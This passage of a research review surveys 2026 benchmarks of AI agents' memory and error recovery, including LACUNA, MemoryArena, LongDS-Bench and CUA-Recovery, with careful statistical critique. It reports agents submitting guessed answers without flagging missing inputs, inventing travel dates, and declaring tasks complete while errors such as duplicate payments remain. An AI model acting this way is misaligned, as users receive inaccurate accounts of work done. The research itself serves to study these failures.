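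The researchers identified these cascade errors by repeating the calculation with the agent's own earlier answers. If the result matched the agent's reply, the agent had calculated correctly from a wrong number. Someone who read only the final steps of such a run would see what looked like a long series of arithmetic mistakes, although restoring a few numbers early on would have prevented them.

The pattern also does not fit the p^n formula, which assumes that each step fails independently. With eight answers kept, missing inputs alone would have left about 36% of the sums correct, but only 16.1% were correct. The loss depends on how many later steps use a wrong result, so two tasks with the same length and similar memory requirements can fail at very different rates.

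A missing number doesn't always cause an error immediately. In all 27 Stepwise Sum trials with restricted memory, the first wrong answer came at the first step with a missing input. In Stepwise Maximum it came later, because a missing number doesn't affect the answer when a larger one is still visible. Since an error can be delayed for some time, the step where it appears may be little help in working out when the agent lost the fact.

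In one example from the logs, step 7 requires the answers to steps 1 and 5, but only the answer to step 5 is still available. GPT-5.6 replied 3090 without mentioning a problem. The correct answer was 6392. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the answers it still had, which did not include step 1's, and also submitted 3090. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the answer to step 1 was unavailable but carried on.

These replies resemble an agent typing a plausible supplier code into a form. But the researchers had switched off every means of recovery, so the agents could not go back, and the replies don't show whether agents do so when they can. The most these agents could do was flag the gap clearly, and only one of the three did so before answering.

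### Recovery cones

The work involved in going back varies widely. If the supplier code is in an email, the agent only has to read one message, but if it has lost a total it calculated from six converted receipts, along with the conversions, it may have to redo them all.

Mehrotra and colleagues define a lost result's recovery cone as all the earlier results and computations needed to rebuild it. Across three kinds of task, the average cone held 13 computations when each answer depended on one earlier answer, 38.5 when it depended on two, and 45.3 when it depended on four. These averages assume that the agent keeps each result it rebuilds. If it instead recomputed a shared earlier result every time a branch needed it, rebuilding a lost result when each answer depends on four others would take about 11 billion computations.

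The size of the cone depends on how the results connect, not on how full the memory was when the agent lost one of them. So a short note of an intermediate total can save much more work than one of a fact the agent could look up again.

The researchers then tested whether agents can work through a cone. In 88 probes, they told a model which result was missing and let it choose which earlier results to read, while the harness did the arithmetic. The model rebuilt the result in 69 probes, each time with the fewest possible reads. In the other 19, it stopped before it had read enough.

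None of the successful probes contained a redundant read, and the failures came from stopping early. This fits the OSWorld 2.0 runs, most of which ended with important work undone or unchecked, but not the idea that agents repeat themselves until they reach a limit. But the early stops may have come mainly from weak models. Results by model are given for only 16 of the probes. In those, GPT-4.1 Mini stopped early in two of its four attempts, while the other three models completed all of theirs.

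The probes also removed the hardest part of handling a hidden dependency, because the agent knew from the start what was missing.

### When looking again does harm

LACUNA's answers depend on exact numbers that the agent cannot get any other way. Fetching information again had less predictable effects in a messier setting, the simulated household tasks of *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent ran on Qwen3-14B, a small model, and acted through text commands. A quarter of the way through a task, the harness showed the agent a description of its surroundings from two actions earlier. The researchers then split the run into two copies with identical histories. In one copy the agent carried on, and in the other the harness inserted an extra "look" command and showed the agent the result.

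When the extra look came four actions after the outdated description, it raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points, and ten tasks succeeded that would otherwise have failed. But eight of those ten also succeeded when the harness ran the command and hid its output, so they can't have needed the content of the new description. One possible reason is that the agent had already received several accurate descriptions since the outdated one. The interruption itself may also have changed what the agent did next.

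The extra look could also cause failures. In a group of 106 tasks with an outdated description, looking again immediately rescued 17 that would have failed and spoiled ten that would have succeeded. When the description had been accurate, looking again rescued two and spoiled six. Those counts are small, and larger models may be less easily disrupted. Still, Xiao and colleagues show why a higher success rate after a recovery step is weak evidence that the agent had been missing a fact. Their hidden-content version, which plays the same role as LACUNA's irrelevant number, produced most of the benefit in the household tasks.

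### Rereading in real coding runs

VESTIGE looks for needed information in coding runs that were not designed as memory tests. From the log of a finished run, it records which files the agent read, changed, and later used again. It then identifies the relevant files from a reference fix, a change known to solve the problem. In all 36 test cases, each with known dependencies and a deliberate distractor, VESTIGE kept every required file and excluded the distractor.

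Mehrotra and colleagues applied VESTIGE to 72,562 runs. Their analysis of rereading used 4,987 of these, in which nine models tried to fix 500 real bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They counted the tokens from each time an agent read a file until it read that file again, overwrote it or finished. They compared failed runs with successful runs on the same bugs, and relevant files with other files.

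For files in general, failed and successful runs showed no clear difference in how rereading changed with distance. For relevant files, rereading declined more steeply in failed runs. Each doubling of the distance multiplied the rereading rate for these files in failed runs by 0.951, relative to both successful runs and the way agents treated other files (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.992, p = .020).

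A drop of 4.9% per doubling sounds small, but it compounds. Ten doublings would give

0.951^10 ≈ 0.61,

a relative rate about 39% lower. But ten doublings from 500 tokens is 512,000 tokens, and the researchers fitted their model only up to 32,000. That range allows six doublings, which give a factor of about 0.74. With the ends of the confidence interval, the factor after six doublings could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.95.

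This is only an association. An agent may skip rereading a relevant file because it has lost track of it, remembers the contents well, or has wrongly decided that the bug is somewhere else. Lost context probably doesn't explain most of these runs. On average they filled between 1% and 16% of the context window, depending on the model, so the file's text was probably still in context.

Other ways of analysing the same runs gave weaker results. When the analysis covered each run only up to the agent's last edit, the difference pointed the same way but could have been chance. When it included only files the agent eventually returned to, it showed no pattern specific to relevant files. The finding is a reason to look more closely at rereading over long distances, but it doesn't establish that a lack of rereading causes failure.

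### Memory demand and difficulty

VESTIGE also estimates memory demand, the amount of file content that the agent has already read at a given point in a run and will use again on the way to the relevant files. If high memory demand caused failures, runs with higher peak demand should fail more often.

In 3,592 runs of Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands, an open-source harness, each doubling of peak demand was associated with 2.2% higher odds of failure after adjustment for run length (p = .027). Adjusting also for the difficulty of each bug, estimated from separate runs, reduced the figure to 1.6%, which was no longer statistically significant (p = .191).

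This is compatible with the LACUNA experiments, which changed what the agent could see but kept the task the same. A coding agent can have a high memory demand and still have everything it needs in view.

The same 3,592 runs are close to a real version of the missing supplier code. In each, the harness had shortened the display of a file and cut a line that the reference fix changes. The agent solved 48.5% of the tasks in the 2,405 runs where it later saw the line before it first edited the file, and 35.8% in the 1,187 runs where it did not.

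The gap of nearly 13 points disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between the tasks, so it isn't good evidence that going back helps. Agents were probably more likely to miss the line in tasks that they would have failed anyway. The adjusted estimate is imprecise, and a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. An agent can also sometimes fix a bug without reading the exact line that the reference fix changes.

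*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found a similar problem with interpreting the length of runs. It studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 bugs. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But hard bugs produce both long runs and failures, so this gap doesn't show that the length of a run causes it to fail. When different agents were compared on the same bug, the successful ones took slightly more steps, 44.0 on average against 39.6, though the better agents may also be more thorough. The length of a failed run is therefore poor evidence that the agent was going in circles or would have done better with less to remember.

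### Gaps that an agent can see

Coding agents often reread files, so the claim that agents rarely return to earlier material is clearly wrong for this kind of work. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) counted rereads by the model Kimi K2.7 on SWE-bench Verified. With its full history in view, the agent took 36.7 steps per bug on average and used 10.9 of them to reread files.

LACUNA then limited the context to 16,000 tokens and tried different ways of shortening the history. This makes it an experiment on rereading, whereas VESTIGE could only observe rereading.

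| How the harness shortened the history | Extra rereads per bug |
|---|---|
| Summarised it | +2.35 |
| Kept only the most recent part | +3.80 |
| Dropped old tool outputs and summarised the rest | +4.68 |
| Dropped long tool outputs but kept a record of each call | +5.04 |

All four methods increased rereading, but a plain summary increased it the least. It was also the only method that led the agent to open fewer new files than before. Nguyen and colleagues think that a summary gives a plausible account of the missing text, so the agent sees no reason to check the source. When the text is removed without a summary, the gap is obvious and the agent fetches the file again.

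If they are right, a harness can discourage backtracking by hiding that anything is missing. In the purchasing example, a summary that says "the email from maintenance named the vendor" might be worse than a note that the agent opened an email from maintenance whose text is no longer available. The experiment doesn't test that directly. Files in a code project also have fixed names and places, and the last method in the table kept a record of which file each command had opened. An agent on a desktop may have no comparable guide to where to look.

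Dropping text in this way did not hurt results in the coding tests. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the related model Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of tasks when the harness dropped long outputs but kept the record of calls, 55.5% when it summarised the history to the same limit, and 59.2% with the full history. Rereading probably contributed to the 61.4% result, but the methods also differ in other ways.

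The amount of rereading also varies widely between runs. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) counted 61 rereads in nine coding sessions, and 24 of those rereads fetched material the agent had read before a compaction. Three sessions accounted for 55 of the 61 rereads and four had none, although every session had at least one compaction.

Each return uses part of the step budget. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) points out that even information an agent can recover in full takes turns to fetch, which matters when turns are limited. Four or five extra rereads per bug fit easily within a budget, but LACUNA could require many more. In one set of Stepwise Maximum runs that allowed recovery, the average number of reads rose from nine with all the needed answers in memory to 322 with room for only an eighth of them. Accuracy over the final 32 steps fell only from 100% to 85%, but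 the agents with the smaller memory averaged about five reads for each of the 64 steps.

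## MemoryArena and LongDS-Bench: facts needed many turns later

In the LACUNA experiments, agents failed because a number they needed had disappeared. MemoryArena and LongDS-Bench can keep the needed fact available to the agent. In both, accuracy falls as the fact lies further back, although distance itself may not be the cause.

### Linked sessions

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a benchmark of 701 tasks covering shopping, group travel, web search, mathematics and physics. The tasks are split into 4,850 subtasks, which an agent completes in separate sessions. When a session ends, the agent loses direct access to what happened in it. A memory system stores some of the record and supplies part of it at the start of the next session. In the simplest memory system, the harness pastes the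 entire history in front of each new subtask, so nothing is lost.

In one shopping task, the agent buys a soundbar described as compact. In the next session it has to buy a wall mount, and the instructions explain that compact soundbars go with articulating mounts, not low-profile ones. They don't mention which soundbar the agent bought. An agent with the full history chose an articulating mount. Another agent searched past sessions by keyword, but the search didn't return the soundbar's description. The agent noted that it didn't know which soundbar it had bought, then bought a low-profile mount.

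As in LACUNA, the agent had no way to go back, because the harness searched the memory only once, at the start of each session, though its behavior looks like that of the agent that knows it lacks the supplier code and carries on.

### Pass rates along a chain of travellers

In group travel planning, one traveller already has a finished itinerary, and five to eight more people join one at a time. The agent plans each newcomer's trip in a new session. A newcomer can state an independent preference, such as a Mexican dinner for about $70 to $82, or ask to join someone else's activity. Newcomers can also define a preference by comparison. Jasmine, for example, wants a second-day breakfast priced within 10% of Rebecca's third-day lunch, at a better-rated restaurant.

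Rebecca's lunch may itself depend on another traveller's choice, and these chains can have up to four links. He and colleagues sort the constraints into levels L0 to L4 by their distance along the chain. L0 is presumably a constraint that depends on nobody else, and each further level adds one link. The number of turns in between doesn't affect the level, so if Rebecca chose her lunch independently, Jasmine's breakfast is at L1 whether Rebecca joined one session earlier or six.

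The pass rates below are for long-context agents, which had the full history in view:

| Level | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Each rate covers only cases where the agent had satisfied the earlier constraints, so the decline doesn't come from earlier errors carrying forward, as it did in LACUNA, where one wrong number spoiled later answers. If anything, this selection should raise the rates at deeper levels, because the chains an agent has got right so far are probably easier. Multiplying the five rates suggests that an agent would satisfy every constraint in a chain less than once in a thousand attempts.

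More than half of the decline comes between L0 and L1, so depending on another person's choice at all seems to cause the largest drop. The last two links account for only three points each.

### Storage and use

He and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent gets close to ideal memory. They gave long-context agents the correct outcomes of all earlier subtasks, along with short summaries of how to do the work. True ideal memory is hard to define for such tasks, since useful experience includes methods as well as facts. The test improved success in all four areas where they tried it:

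| Tasks completed | Shopping | Travel | Search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1% | 0% | 6% | 26% |
| With near-ideal memory | 2.6% | 5% | 11% | 42% |

The correct outcomes replaced the agents' own earlier mistakes, and the shorter account may have been easier to use. The gains can't come from restoring information the harness had dropped, because the agents already had the full history.

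He and colleagues conclude from the low scores that storage is not the main problem, and that agents also struggle to reason with what they remember. The results support the first claim well for these agents. The second is harder to establish because some of the work is difficult even without a dependency. Agents failed about half of the L0 constraints, for example. In LACUNA, by contrast, the researchers first confirmed that each model could do the task when it could see all the information.

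One of the published case studies does look like a failure to use a fact. Rebecca's lunch cost $48, so Jasmine's breakfast had to cost between $43.20 and $52.80. The long-context agent chose a restaurant at $19, even though its history was only about 20,000 characters, or a few thousand words, and fit easily in the context window. An agent with a 3,000-character summary that linked Jasmine's request to the $48 lunch chose a breakfast at $45, within the required range.

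In another case, the agent failed because a summary left out the group's departure city and dates. The agent filled in plausible ones and searched for flights from New York on 1 March 2026, but the group was leaving from St. Petersburg on 16 March 2022.

Results from a stronger model suggest that storage can matter a great deal, because a model that can use the full history can lose more when a memory system leaves something out. With the full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 89% of the travel constraints on average, compared with 52% for GPT-5-mini. When Sonnet relied on one of four memory systems instead, its score fell to between 12% and 47%. GPT-5-mini still scored about 50% with the better retrieval systems.

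Sonnet still completed none of the group trips. It got everything right for one traveller in five, and a trip counts as completed only if the plan is right for every traveller.

### Scores since February

*Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) reported new MemoryArena results in November. Its system keeps every past conversation and builds an index of short facts that point back to the original text. It also starts each session with a summary of the task's current state. The table shows averages over the five areas, counting mathematics and physics separately.

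| Memory | Subtasks completed | Tasks completed | Travel plans completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Full history | 30.3% | 14.8% | 2.3% |
| Letta | 31.2% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Leto | 32.0% | 18.3% | 2.7% |

Leto completed one of the 270 group trips, and no other system in the comparison completed any. Its overall lead over Letta, an existing memory system, is tiny. With only 20 physics tasks, one task changes the average completion rate by a percentage point.

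An agent with no memory still completed 23.4% of the subtasks, and giving it the full history raised that by only about seven percentage points. Many of the subtasks that these agents can do evidently don't require memory. The agent without memory completed none of the group travel plans, so that task does require it.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, reported an average completion rate of 20.5% for their own company's product and 13.6% for the best alternative they tested. They used GPT-5-mini and caution that the result doesn't establish the best performance on the benchmark. None of the systems they tested completed a group trip. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which met between 2.6% and 4.0% of the travel constraints, depending on the type of memory. The gap between these scores and Sonnet's 89% suggests that the model matters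 at least as much as the memory system.

All of these results come from small or older models. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026), another November study, also used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. The leading models of late 2026 may do much better on group travel, since Sonnet 4.6 was far ahead of GPT-5-mini.

Chen and Paracha also ran PrefEval, which comes closer to testing a hidden dependency. A user mentions a preference, then makes a request ten unrelated turns later without repeating it. An agent on GPT-4o-mini followed the preference in 3.3% of cases, even though the whole conversation was in its context window. With Leto, which put standing preferences in a short user profile, the rate was 60.5%. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but the comparison shows that an agent can have a fact in its context and still need a reminder that it applies.

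### Changing definitions in a data analysis

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether agents can keep track of facts that change. It has 68 tasks with 2,225 turns, built from public data-analysis notebooks. Each turn is one request from the user, which the agent may take up to 40 steps to answer. The agent writes and runs code in a notebook that keeps its variables and results between turns.

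Suppose the user defines "high-activity" as having at least 10 sessions. Later the user raises the cutoff to 20 for the rest of the analysis, then asks for one result using a cutoff of 5, and finally asks to revisit the original definition. The agent has to know which cutoff applies at each point. The researchers removed some reminders of earlier filters and definitions from the requests, which made the dependencies less explicit. They checked that each request still had only one correct answer.

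They measure each request's dependencies by *breadth*, the number of earlier turns it directly depends on, and *span*, the number of turns back to the farthest one. In an analysis of Netflix's markets, turn 24 uses a list of markets from turn 23 and scores from turn 12. If those are its only dependencies, turn 24 has a breadth of 2 and a span of 12. Across the benchmark, the average breadth is 2.9 and the average span is 11.3.

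The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.5% of the turns correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 43.5%. Averaged across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. It also fell sharply as breadth or span increased. Xu and colleagues report no scores for people, so it's unclear whether human analysts would have kept better track.

The type of request made a large difference:

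| What the request does | Accuracy, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Sets up a new definition or result | 44.4% |
| Changes a definition from then on | 32.2% |
| Changes a definition for one turn only | 28.5% |
| Returns to an earlier version | 22.2% |

The turns in the last row require a form of backtracking, but the user tells the agent to do it. Agents still got more than three quarters of them wrong, so failing to think of going back is not the only reason they struggle with earlier material.

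Few of the errors came from simply forgetting earlier information. Xu and colleagues used the coding agent Codex to label 3,207 wrong answers, and people who labelled a sample without seeing Codex's labels agreed with them in 81.5% of cases. The largest of the three categories specific to long tasks was the cascade, the same kind of inherited error as in LACUNA's sums. Choosing or restoring the wrong version of a definition also accounted for many errors, and both problems were more common than failing to recall earlier information.

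The step limit probably explains even fewer. GPT-5.4 averaged 69 steps per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 170, which is about two to five steps per turn, and the limit was 40 per turn. Sonnet took the most steps but was only third in accuracy. The agents also took fewer steps per turn as a task went on, 4.3 fewer on average by the late stages. Xu and colleagues suspect that the agents were checking less and relying more on their earlier results. Some of the drop may be harmless, since an agent doesn't have to load and clean the same data again.

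### Clearing the notebook

If agents rely too much on bad earlier results, removing them might help. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 by clearing its notebook once during each task. The agent lost its variables and intermediate results but kept the full conversation, including its past answers and the code it had run. It could recompute what it needed, but only by going back to the conversation.

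The researchers compared accuracy on the turns after the reset with accuracy on the same turns in a normal run. The reset helped slightly on tasks where the agent had answered less than 70% of those turns correctly in the normal run, and hurt substantially where it had answered more than 70% correctly. They conclude that a reset can clear errors but also destroys useful work.

That is plausible, but the grouping would produce a similar pattern by chance. A task that went unusually badly in the normal run would tend to go better in any second run, and one that went unusually well would tend to go worse. A second normal run of the same tasks would show how much of the change came from the reset. Without one, the slight benefit for struggling agents is weak evidence that forcing them to rebuild their work helps.

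### Are distant facts just harder to use?

Tasks that need older facts may also be harder, so accuracy could fall with distance even if agents had perfect memories. Neither MemoryArena's levels nor LongDS-Bench's spans rule this out.

In MemoryArena, an L0 constraint can require only a search for a Mexican restaurant in a price range. A constraint at L1 or beyond can require the agent to find another traveller's choice, calculate a price limit from it and then search. That extra work could account for much of the drop from 0.48 to 0.29. It explains the decline from L1 to L4 less obviously, although the constraints also differ between those levels.

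The problem is worse in LongDS-Bench, because its accuracy figures include mistakes carried over from earlier turns. A turn that depends on more of the earlier work has more chances to inherit a mistake. Requests to return to an earlier version also necessarily come late, after errors have had time to build up. Supplying the correct earlier results before each turn, as He and colleagues did in their near-ideal memory test, would separate inherited mistakes from new ones.

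HORIZON, the benchmark that Wang, Bai and colleagues published in April 2026, comes closer to a controlled comparison because it lengthens tasks within one family. It either inserts necessary steps into an existing task, such as extra permission checks in an operating system, or combines several independent tasks into one. Each longer set of tasks also includes all the tasks from the shorter one.

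In tests of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, success held fairly steady or declined gradually over the first few extensions, then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few extensions, while success on operating-system and database tasks held up longer. The two models also became harder to tell apart once both were failing most of the time.

This design keeps the kind of work the same, but longer tasks contain more of it. Combining independent tasks creates no dependency between them, and the p^n formula alone predicts some decline. HORIZON is therefore better evidence about the effect of task length than about whether agents can use facts from much earlier turns.

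Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning errors and memory failures become the main types of failure as tasks get longer. They classify three types of failure as rare in short tasks: losing information, ignoring information that is still in view, and building on earlier mistakes. But their published breakdown combines tasks of all lengths, so it doesn't show how the share of each failure type changes with length.

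Chen and Paracha control best for the difficulty of later subtasks, because they ran each memory system and an agent without memory on the same subtasks. If later subtasks are harder, they are harder for both. In shopping, Leto's advantage over the agent without memory grew from 1.3 percentage points at the first purchase to 7.3 at the sixth. In web search, it grew from zero at the first question to about 14 points at the eighth. There is nothing to remember at the first purchase, so the 1.3-point difference there is a rough estimate of the noise.

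The growing advantage shows that later subtasks depend more on memory. It doesn't show that a fact from six sessions ago is harder to use than one from the previous session, because later subtasks can also draw on more facts. Testing that would require keeping the final request the same and changing when the fact appears. For example, the supplier code could appear at step 12 in one run and step 120 in another, with the purchasing form at step 140 in both.

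## CUA-Recovery: agents resuming their own failed runs

MemoryArena and LongDS-Bench compare tasks by how far back a needed fact lies. In *CUA-Recovery* (October 2026), Hu, Li and colleagues instead varied the number of steps between an agent's mistake and its next chance to correct it. They collected failed runs, located the step where each went wrong, and had the same agent resume up to 25 steps later without warning it of the mistake. The study measures separately whether an agent notices a mistake and whether it then finishes the task.

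### Joining short tasks into long ones

The tasks come from *MyPCBench* (2026), a set of 184 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop belonging to Michael Scott, a fictional office manager. He has 17 web applications, including a bank, a calendar and a food delivery service, and is already logged in to all of them. Most of the tasks are fairly short, taking a capable agent 20 to 45 steps.

Hu and colleagues made longer tasks with a system called ReRail. It turns each task into a graph of operations, records what data each operation reads and writes, and runs the graph on a fresh copy of the desktop to get the correct value at every point. ReRail then joins two tasks when the first task's output can replace a value given in the second task's instruction.

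Suppose one task is to find the date of a flight and another is to book a restaurant table for 12 June. The joined task could be to book a table for the evening of the flight, so the agent has to find the date first. ReRail produced 477 workflows like this. A typical one combines three original tasks and has 22 operations.

The instruction in such a task can include the fact that the booking depends on the flight, so the dependency isn't necessarily hidden as the supplier code was. But a mistake stays hidden. If the agent reads the wrong date, the restaurant's form accepts it and the later screens look normal. This is a latent error, which the agent has already made but whose effects aren't yet visible.

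The researchers also checked that mistakes in these workflows would matter by planting one wrong value at a time, such as a date shifted by a day, and rerunning the workflow. In one batch of 17,857 tests, a third of the wrong values triggered no check and left the final outputs and stored data unchanged. The researchers kept only workflows in which at least half of the planted errors had a detectable effect.

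### A mistake at step 3 that surfaced at step 43

In one run, the user asks for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a chain of salad restaurants. At step 3, Kimi-K3 fails to open the order history, which would show what he usually has, and carries on without it. The error surfaces only at step 43, when the agent reports that it has completed the task. It could have tried the order history again at any step in between.

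Step 3 is the root-cause step, the earliest action that the agent doesn't undo and without which it could still have completed the task. In 619 failed runs by six agents, Hu and colleagues located this step and the first step where the error became explicit. The median gap between the two was 17 steps, and 78.1% of the errors surfaced at least three steps after the root cause. The error became explicit before the recording ended in 602 of the runs, and in 361 of those (60.0%) it did so only at the final step.

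The 60% figure probably includes many runs in which the mistake was how the run ended. The researchers attributed 10.8% of the failures to stopping too early and 12.7% to running out of budget, and these errors can hardly become explicit until near the end.

The delays also depend on where the agent looked. If Kimi-K3 had opened the order history at step 10, the mistake would have been obvious then. A long delay can mean that the software showed no sign of the mistake, or that the agent never went back to a source that would have shown it.

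Two failures by the agent EvoCUA-32B show the difference between an error that is hard to notice and one that the agent fails to recognize despite clear evidence. In the first, a document listed ten categories of trophy, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. To catch the mistake, it would have had to count again. In the second, the agent tried to type a command into a terminal, but the command never arrived. Although the screen showed an idle, empty prompt, the agent decided that the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row until its budget ran out. Neither a better memory nor a larger budget would have helped, because everything it needed was already on the screen.

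### What happened when agents resumed

To create a test state, the researchers replayed a failed run to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after its root cause. They first repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so that each state contained exactly one. The agent then received the task and the recorded history and continued for up to 100 more steps. It had three tries at each state. The 100 test tasks produced 2,250 states.

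A language model judged whether the agent had noticed the problem, based on the first three passages of reasoning the agent wrote after the takeover. The agent had to mention something wrong in the earlier work, but not the exact mistake. A task counted as completed if any of the three tries met every requirement. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result across the six depths. The last column gives each agent's results on the original MyPCBench tasks, also with three tries.

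| Agent | States | Noticed the error | Completed the task | Completed original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0% | 0.0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14.3–25.8% | 0.0–1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1% | 0.0–0.9% | 5.1% |

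No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any depth, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 44.0% of the errors five steps after the mistake, but it completed none of the tasks at that depth.

The three open models at the bottom of the table account for 83% of the states, because weaker agents fail more often. The delays reported above probably describe those models better than they describe GPT 5.5.

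Hu and colleagues conclude that an agent's success from a clean start doesn't predict how well it notices errors. Kimi-K3 completed two thirds of the original tasks but noticed fewer of its own mistakes than OpenCUA-72B, which completed 5.1%. *Recovery-Bench*, an earlier test that started agents from failed runs in a terminal, also found that agents that do well from a fresh start don't always recover well. GPT-5 did relatively poorly from a fresh start but much better at recovering.

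The completion figures are harder to compare because the last column covers the original short tasks, whereas the recovery results cover long, joined tasks that the agent had already failed. Some of those failures would probably have happened even without the inherited mistake. A useful control would have the agent take over one step before the mistake and measure how often it finishes.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, appear to have run something close to this control on shorter desktop tasks. They tested takeovers at depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5 steps, and they say that at depth 0 the agent inherits only verified correct steps. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks from depth 0, 46.1% from depth 1 and 33.5% from depth 5. If depth 0 is free of errors, the agent failed 45% of the tasks without inheriting a mistake, and five steps of building on a mistake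 lowered its completion rate by about another 22 points.

In CUA-Recovery, success didn't fall as consistently with distance from the mistake. GPT 5.5 completed 20.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake (depth 0) and 25.5% when it took over 20 steps later. The screenshot of the mistake is still in view at depth 0, so losing sight of it can't explain why about four out of five of those attempts failed.

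The completion rates may also be slightly too low. Human judges checked 80 tasks attempted by two of the open models and passed 20. The language model that did the scoring passed 15 of those 20 and none of the other 60.

### Noticing without repairing

Noticing the error helped agents only a little, which suggests that unnoticed errors aren't the main problem. Hu and colleagues compared individual runs and found that, averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error, against 12.2% when it didn't. All six agents did at least slightly better when they noticed.

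These rates are higher than most of the completion rates in the table, even though they come from single attempts and the table counts a success in any of three. The likely reason is that the scoring differed. A program scored the single attempts by checking the final state, while a language model scored the runs in the table by checking every listed requirement. The 15.6% and 12.2% can be compared with each other but not with the table.

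The gap between them is small, but the true gap could be larger or smaller. An agent that noticed the mistake after its third passage of reasoning was counted as not noticing, which would shrink the measured gap. Agents may also have been more likely to notice obvious mistakes, which may be easier to repair, and that would widen it.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, ran an experiment that avoids part of this problem, because they decided what the agent was told. They saved 129 states that followed real mistakes in tasks where agents call tools instead of operating a screen. In a typical mistake, an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and gets a message that the change succeeded. Twelve models then resumed from these states, most of them inheriting another model's history, with four levels of help:

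| What the agent was told | Runs that corrected the error (of 1,437) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 |
| That an earlier action was wrong | 33 |
| Which action was wrong | 33 |
| What the action had changed and how to repair it | 151 |

Telling agents that they had made a mistake, or even where, made almost no difference to how often they corrected it. Giving them a repair plan raised the number of corrections more than fivefold, but only to about one run in ten. These results are stronger evidence that noticing an error isn't enough than the comparison of aware and unaware runs.

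GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest of the twelve models, didn't fit this pattern. On customer-service tasks, it corrected 24% of its errors without help, 29% when warned of an error, 37% when told where the error was, and 42% when given a plan. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, and some were very small, so the finding that a warning doesn't help may not apply to better agents.

Many of the mistakes may also have been impossible to fix. Dokme and colleagues found a working fix for 57 of the 129, proved that 15 had none, and couldn't tell for the other 57. Where a working fix existed, the best model completed 54% of its recoveries with a plan. CUA-Recovery also contains irreversible mistakes, such as the trophy order, so in some of its states an agent may only be able to report the problem.

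In a separate test, the harness corrected the error before handing over control, but the agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. In one group of tasks across personal apps, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Completing a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent went back and fixed its mistake.

Part of the gap between noticing a mistake and finishing the task comes from how hard it is for agents to operate software. Bu and colleagues tested GPT 5.1 alone and with a second model that worked out where on the screen to click. Both versions noticed about 34% of the mistakes. Five steps after the mistake, GPT 5.1 completed 11.2% of the tasks alone and 29.1% with the second model's help.

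Agents may also be able to repair more than they try to. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) found that desktop agents rarely return to an earlier state unprompted, but that their success rises more than tenfold when they are explicitly told which state to restore.

### When the mistake leaves the screenshot history

The harness in CUA-Recovery keeps only the 20 most recent screenshots, so at a depth of 25 steps the agent can no longer see the screen where the mistake happened. If lost information were a major cause of failure, recovery should become harder between depths 20 and 25.

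At first sight it does. Each cell below gives the share of errors noticed, then the share of tasks completed, for the four agents that completed any tasks at depth 20.

| Agent | 15 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |

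All four completed fewer tasks at depth 25 than at depth 20, although GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 detected more of the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that as a mistake spreads, its consequences become easier to see, but the screenshot that shows where it began drops out of the history, so the agent can detect that something is wrong but can't work out what.

This is plausible, but the drop comes mostly from unusually good results at depth 20. GPT 5.5's 18.9% at depth 25 is close to its 20.1% at depths 0 and 15. Kimi-K3 did better at depth 25 than at depths 5 and 10, when the screenshot was still available. Claude Opus 4.8 completed nothing at depth 25, but it had also completed nothing at depths 0 and 5. GPT 5.5 and EvoCUA-32B did have their worst results after the screenshot disappeared, but these were less than two percentage points below their next-worst results.

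The samples are also small. GPT 5.5 had 69 states across all six depths, about a dozen per depth. Claude Opus 4.8's drop from 7.7% to zero may represent one or two tasks.

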